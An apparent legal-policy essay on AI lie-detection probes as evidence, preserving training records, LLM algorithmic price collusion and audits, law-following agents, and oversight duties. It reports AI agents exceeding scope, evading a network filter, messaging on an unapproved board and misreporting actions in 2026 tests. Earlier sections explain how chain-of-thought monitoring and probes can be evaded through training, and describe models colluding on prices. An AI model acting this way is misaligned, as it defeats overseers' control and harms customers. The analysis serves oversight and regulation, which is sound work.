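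A probe that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest statements is about 73 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest statement. Suppose the other evidence makes it equally likely that the chatbot's "two" was a lie or a misreading. A flag then raises the probability of a lie to almost 99%. If the probe does not flag the statement, the probability falls only to about 21%, which does not disprove dishonesty.

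The table shows the highest false-alarm rate at which a flag would meet each standard of proof, if the probe still caught 73.2% of lies. Courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt, so the 95% threshold is illustrative.

| Probability of a lie on the other evidence | Civil case (more likely than not) | Criminal case (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any probe better than guessing | 3.9% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 0.43% |
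| 1% | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A probe used as supporting evidence would usually be in the top row, where a false-alarm rate of a few percent is tolerable. If the prosecution's case depended on the probe, it would be in one of the lower rows and would need a rate well below 1%, with evidence that this rate applies to the particular model and kind of lie. The near-chance results on trained lies suggest that, for now, no court should convict anyone in a case that depends on a probe. A regulator deciding whether to open an investigation can accept many more false alarms.

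American federal judges consider a technique's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, and they have long been wary of lie detectors for people. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that kept polygraph results out of military trials, noting the lack of consensus that they were reliable. Probes would face a similar objection, but the training record would not, since it consists of ordinary business documents.

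### Keeping the evidence usable

A developer can ruin a model's written reasoning as evidence without deleting any of it. If an automated grader penalises a model during training for writing "I will say two" in its reasoning, the model may learn to omit such statements but still give the false number. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of signal in about 8% of training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an article by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The article says this makes the model's reasoning much less trustworthy. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring that reasoning in its risk report.

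OpenAI made a similar mistake, investigated it and concluded that the effects were probably not substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. An outsider could make this judgment only because OpenAI had published its analysis.

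A statute could prohibit developers from letting graders see the reasoning, but penalties for accidental exposure would discourage them from reporting it. It may be better to require developers to record what each grader could see and to report any exposure. A developer that had trained on the reasoning could then not use the fact that the reasoning looks innocent as a defence. The same principle applies to probes and confessions. If training penalises a model whenever a probe flags it, the model may learn to evade the probe while still lying, and Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors against this kind of training. Regulators could therefore keep some probes secret from the developer.

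The developer also has to keep the records. In American federal courts, a party's duty to preserve evidence generally begins when it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. By the time the ticket buyer complains, the developer may have replaced the model and deleted the old version. A statute could require the developer to keep each released version of the model, with its reward code, test results and instructions, for a fixed period, and require the seller to keep the conversation logs. Storing every activation would be very expensive, but an expert can recompute the activations if the exact model and the full conversation survive.

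### What auditors would need to see

An auditor who can only chat with a model cannot run a probe on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues could run one because they used models whose weights, the numbers set in training, are public. Zhang and colleagues tested several commercial models whose weights are not public, so they fed the transcripts into a different, public model and probed that instead. This can reveal suspicious text, but the activations come from the model reading the statement, not the one that made it, so a court could not use them to prove what the first model believed.

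To check a claim about what a model believes, an auditor would need the original model's activations and its full reasoning, not a summary. To check a claim about what the company knew, the auditor would need the training record and permission to interview the people who wrote it. The EU's AI Act already requires most developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, what a model is designed to optimise for, and allows the Commission to request access to the model itself. Developers will object that such access exposes trade secrets and makes models easier to steal. Song and colleagues call for research on secure infrastructure that would allow thorough audits while protecting intellectual property. An auditor could, for example, run an agreed probe on the developer's own computers and take away only the results.

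The ticket seller could not provide most of this, because it bought access to a model that runs on the developer's computers. The seller has the conversation logs and its own instructions to the chatbot. A customer who wanted the activations or the reward design would have to seek an order against the developer, a company she has never dealt with.

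## Can the law require an AI system to be cooperative?

The law usually requires cooperation by naming a party and specifying what someone must do for that party. For example, a court that orders a developer to hand over its reward design is forcing it to cooperate with a customer it has never met. The developer complies by producing the documents, even unwillingly, and is in breach if it withholds them.

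### Acts that breach a duty to cooperate

American law reads a duty of good faith into every contract. A party can breach it by obstructing the other side's work, for example. Canadian courts also recognise a duty of honest performance. In *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), a group of condominium corporations decided in spring to end a contractor's snow-clearing contract but did not tell him until September. Over the summer they let him think that a renewal was likely, and he did extra work for free in the hope of getting it. They gave the ten days' notice that the contract required and had no duty to disclose their decision earlier. The Supreme Court of Canada still held them liable, because they had knowingly misled him about the contract.

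A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a company director, owes more than honesty. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), two men invested together in the lease of a New York hotel, which one of them managed. Shortly before the lease ran out, the owner offered the manager a new, larger lease, and he took it without telling his partner. New York's highest court gave the partner a share because the manager should have disclosed the offer. Good intentions are not always a defence. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), the House of Lords made two people give up a profit they had earned using information obtained on a trust's behalf, because they had not obtained proper consent, even though they had acted honestly and made money for the trust too.

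An ordinary shop owes its customers no such loyalty, so the ticket chatbot need not mention a cheaper rival. This might change if a company offered a personal booking agent that promised to find the customer the best seats. If the company secretly took a commission from one seller, a court could treat the company as a fiduciary and the commission as a breach of its duty.

Duties to an authority are the easiest to check. A witness who ignores a valid subpoena can be in contempt of court. In American federal courts, a party that had a duty to keep electronic records but didn't take reasonable steps to do so may have to make up for the harm to its opponent's case. Only a party that meant to deprive its opponent of the records faces the harshest sanctions, such as an instruction that jurors may assume the records were unfavourable. A seller whose chatbot refused to give an inspector the seat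 count could breach a duty to answer, even without making a false statement.

### Pricing software that cooperates with the wrong party

A statute that required AI systems to be cooperative, without specifying with whom, would not prohibit them from cooperating with each other at customers' expense. For example, two websites might resell tickets for the same concert, each using software that learns which prices earn the most. If each program learns that the other responds to a price cut with its own, both may keep their prices high.

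Antitrust law has trouble with it too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires an agreement between competitors. European Union law similarly requires an "agreement" or "concerted practice" (Brambilla, 2026, *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*). If the two websites' managers had agreed on a price by email, they would be liable even if software carried out the plan. But the programs only track each other's public prices. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described this kind of parallel pricing, called tacit collusion, as "not in itself unlawful".

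Looking for an agreement gives courts something they can prove, since they cannot read a manager's mind to learn why she kept her price high. Judges have also doubted that they could order a remedy. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how a court could tell a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, concludes that software that learns to collude without human involvement does not violate Section 1. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disagrees and argues that the assumptions that led courts to tolerate tacit collusion between companies do not hold for algorithms.

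### A simulated market with two language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary language models would price in this way. Two copies of GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period, but the two could not exchange messages. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion.

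Each product cost 1 to make. If each firm had chosen its most profitable price given the other's, both would have charged 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales, and prices under it averaged about 1.69 over the last fifty periods. The other repeated an instruction not to undermine profitability, and it led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level.

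In February 2026 they repeated the test of the second prompt with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The average price was 1.79, and both prices and profits were about 22% above the competitive level.

The models' notes help explain the result. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether the notes affected the prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an early period and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had originally.

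The simulated market was much simpler than a real one, so the study cannot show how common such pricing is. But it shows that a seller could benefit from collusion without planning it. The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it said it would not. A seller who relied on that answer would have acted in good faith, and an investigator who searched the seller's emails for an agreement would find none.

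### Rules for the prices themselves

Harrington would make it illegal for a pricing algorithm to reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting, even if the companies had no agreement. One example is a program that charges €60 for as long as its rival does, drops to €35 for two weeks if the rival cuts its price to €50, and then returns to €60. A program that dropped to €50 because that was now its most profitable price would be competing normally. Investigators can examine a program for the banned strategy, which they can't do when the strategy exists only in a manager's head.

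That examination is harder for learned systems. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that the code of a neural network gives little information about its behaviour. Simulated markets cover only a tiny share of the situations the program may meet, and a developer could hide collusion from the test, as Volkswagen hid its emissions. They propose auditing the prices the seller actually charged.

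Their audit measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each of its prices with a better one while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Let p_t be the price in period t, c the cost of a ticket and x_t(p) the number of tickets the seller would have sold at price p. Let σ be a replacement rule, such as "charge €50 whenever you charged €60". Over T periods, the regret is the largest value, across all such rules, of

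(1/T) Σ [(σ(p_t) − c) x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) x_t(p_t)].

Suppose a ticket costs the seller €20, and it sells 100 a day at €60, for a profit of €4,000. If it would have sold 160 at €50, its profit would have been €4,800, so its regret is at least €800 a day. A competitive seller would have cut its price. This seller fails the audit whether it kept its price high because it expected retaliation or because it is bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues think this is fair because known algorithms reliably bring regret close to zero, whatever other sellers do.

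The audit checks each price separately because a good average could otherwise hide collusion. In one example, with prices on a scale from 0 to 1, a seller recognises customers who cannot pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. A simpler test would clear this seller because no single price for all customers would have earned it more. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the audit detects this.

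Nobody can observe how many tickets the seller would have sold at €50 on a day when it charged €60. The original audit therefore requires the software to give every price some chance of being chosen and to record those chances, so that an auditor can estimate sales at the other prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement because a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. For prices the seller never tried, they assume the sales figures that make the seller's regret as high as the data allow.

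The audit partly answers Breyer's question. A seller passes the audit by responding to its rivals' current prices, so a court would not have to decide what the seller expected them to do next. But this would change the law considerably, since a seller would fail if it kept its price high because it correctly expected a price war, which a human manager may lawfully do.

A seller can also cheat by overstating its costs, because an auditor who does not know them has to accept any plausible figure. If the ticket seller could pass off its cost as €40, its profit would appear to be €2,000 at €60 and only €1,600 at €50, and its high price would look sensible. In simulations by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, learning algorithms that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the range of permitted costs extended far above the true figure.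 A regulator would therefore have to investigate costs as well as prices.

Some governments may prefer a simpler rule, such as San Francisco's outright ban on automated rent-setting, but a ban also excludes software that would make rents more competitive. The audit is more selective, but it covers only what a seller did over a particular period, so passing it does not guarantee that the same software will price competitively next year.

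### Agents that refuse illegal orders

An AI agent that works for a user raises a different problem, because it may cooperate with the user too readily. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to be loyal only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to act illegally even if its user ordered it to or would benefit. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user. A law-following chatbot would refuse if the ticket seller told it to claim that two seats remained when the lookup showed forty.

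Under this proposal, the law would place duties on the AI agent itself, without giving it rights or making it a person. Human agents have their own duty to obey the law, even when an employer orders otherwise, and the law governing employers and agents assumes they have it. Without the proposed change, software that replaced them would have no such duty.

The gap is most serious in government. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who orders a prisoner's medicine withheld, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system had given the order, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a person under that law, and the state might be immune. The developer or user would still be responsible for making sure an AI system follows the law. In high-stakes government roles,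 someone might have to show that the system does so before it could start work.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects to treating software as a legal agent and instead uses agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. The practical difference may be small. A program cannot pay a fine, so a duty placed on it mostly serves as a standard for the people who design it. For laws that require a mental state, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several approaches besides ascribing intent to the agent. One is to ask whether it made a false statement where a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

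### Unclear laws and unjust ones

To follow the law, an agent must work out what the law requires. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but the prediction must not assume that the agent can bribe the judge or hide evidence, and many questions about government power never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this problem open, but they suggest limiting it by focusing on the most important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional law, and by letting agents take some legal risk and consult human lawyers in hard cases. This approach is reasonable for fraud or murder, but it is less helpful for a sales agent, whose hardest questions concern phrases like "likely to mislead".

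Some harmful conduct is also legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an act that is harmless when people do it may become harmful when AI systems do it at far greater speed or scale. Pricing software may be an example. If Harrington is right about the Sherman Act, a law-following agent could keep ticket prices high by tacit collusion without breaking Section 1. The agent would have no legal reason to behave differently unless legislators changed the law.

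Unjust laws are a more serious objection. In a dictatorship, an agent that rigorously followed the law might report dissidents. O'Keefe and colleagues list this problem among the questions for further research. They argue that in a constitutional state, law-following agents would make tyranny harder, because would-be dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out illegal orders, and some refuse. Replacing these people with software that obeyed any order would remove that resistance, but law-following software would preserve some of it. This is a good argument against agents that obey any order, but it does not help where the ruler also writes the law. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want law to be the only constraint on AI systems, and they leave room for agents to reason morally.

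### Duties to an overseer

An agent can also cooperate with the people who supervise it through acts that someone can check. The table lists three duties that a statute or contract could impose on the company that runs the agent.

| Duty | Breach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the authorised scope | The agent uses, or tries to use, a system or account outside its written permissions | The permissions and the access logs |
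| Report actions accurately | The agent's report describes something it did not do, or omits something it had to include | The report and a log that the agent cannot edit |
| Stop when told | The agent starts a new action after a fixed time has passed since the order | The times of the order and of later actions |

None of these duties requires proof of what the agent believed or intended. They are also broader than California's SB 53, which covers a model's deception of its developer only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

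The wording still needs care. An agent told to "do whatever it takes" to repair a website has no clear scope, so it is hard to tell when the agent has exceeded it. An agent that stops in the middle of a refund may leave a customer with neither her money nor her ticket, so a rule requiring agents to stop when ordered should let them finish or reverse such a step. The rule must also identify who can give the order, or a thief could disable a security agent by telling it to stop.

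The duties also protect only the overseer. The original ticket chatbot used only the systems it had permission to use, and nobody asked it for a report or told it to stop. It could have met every duty in the table while telling customers that two seats remained, so customers need a separate duty of truthfulness.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had also exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. Both acts breached the duty to stay within scope. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That motive might matter to a criminal court, but it would be irrelevant under this duty.

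In September, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This was another breach of scope, though apparently a much less harmful one. OpenAI ended the run. The duty to stop would have been at issue only if the agent had continued after being ordered to stop.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, breached both the duty to stay within scope and the duty to report. The inaccurate reports may be the more serious problem for an overseer. An overseer can correct an agent that exceeds its permissions and admits it, but may never learn of the breach if the agent's report leaves it out.

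Anthropic announced in July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up incorrectly. The models may also have exceeded their scope, depending on what they had permission to attack. If their instructions limited them to the test's own computers, they exceeded it. If the instructions covered any computer they could reach, the models acted within their permission, and the fault lay with the company that gave it.
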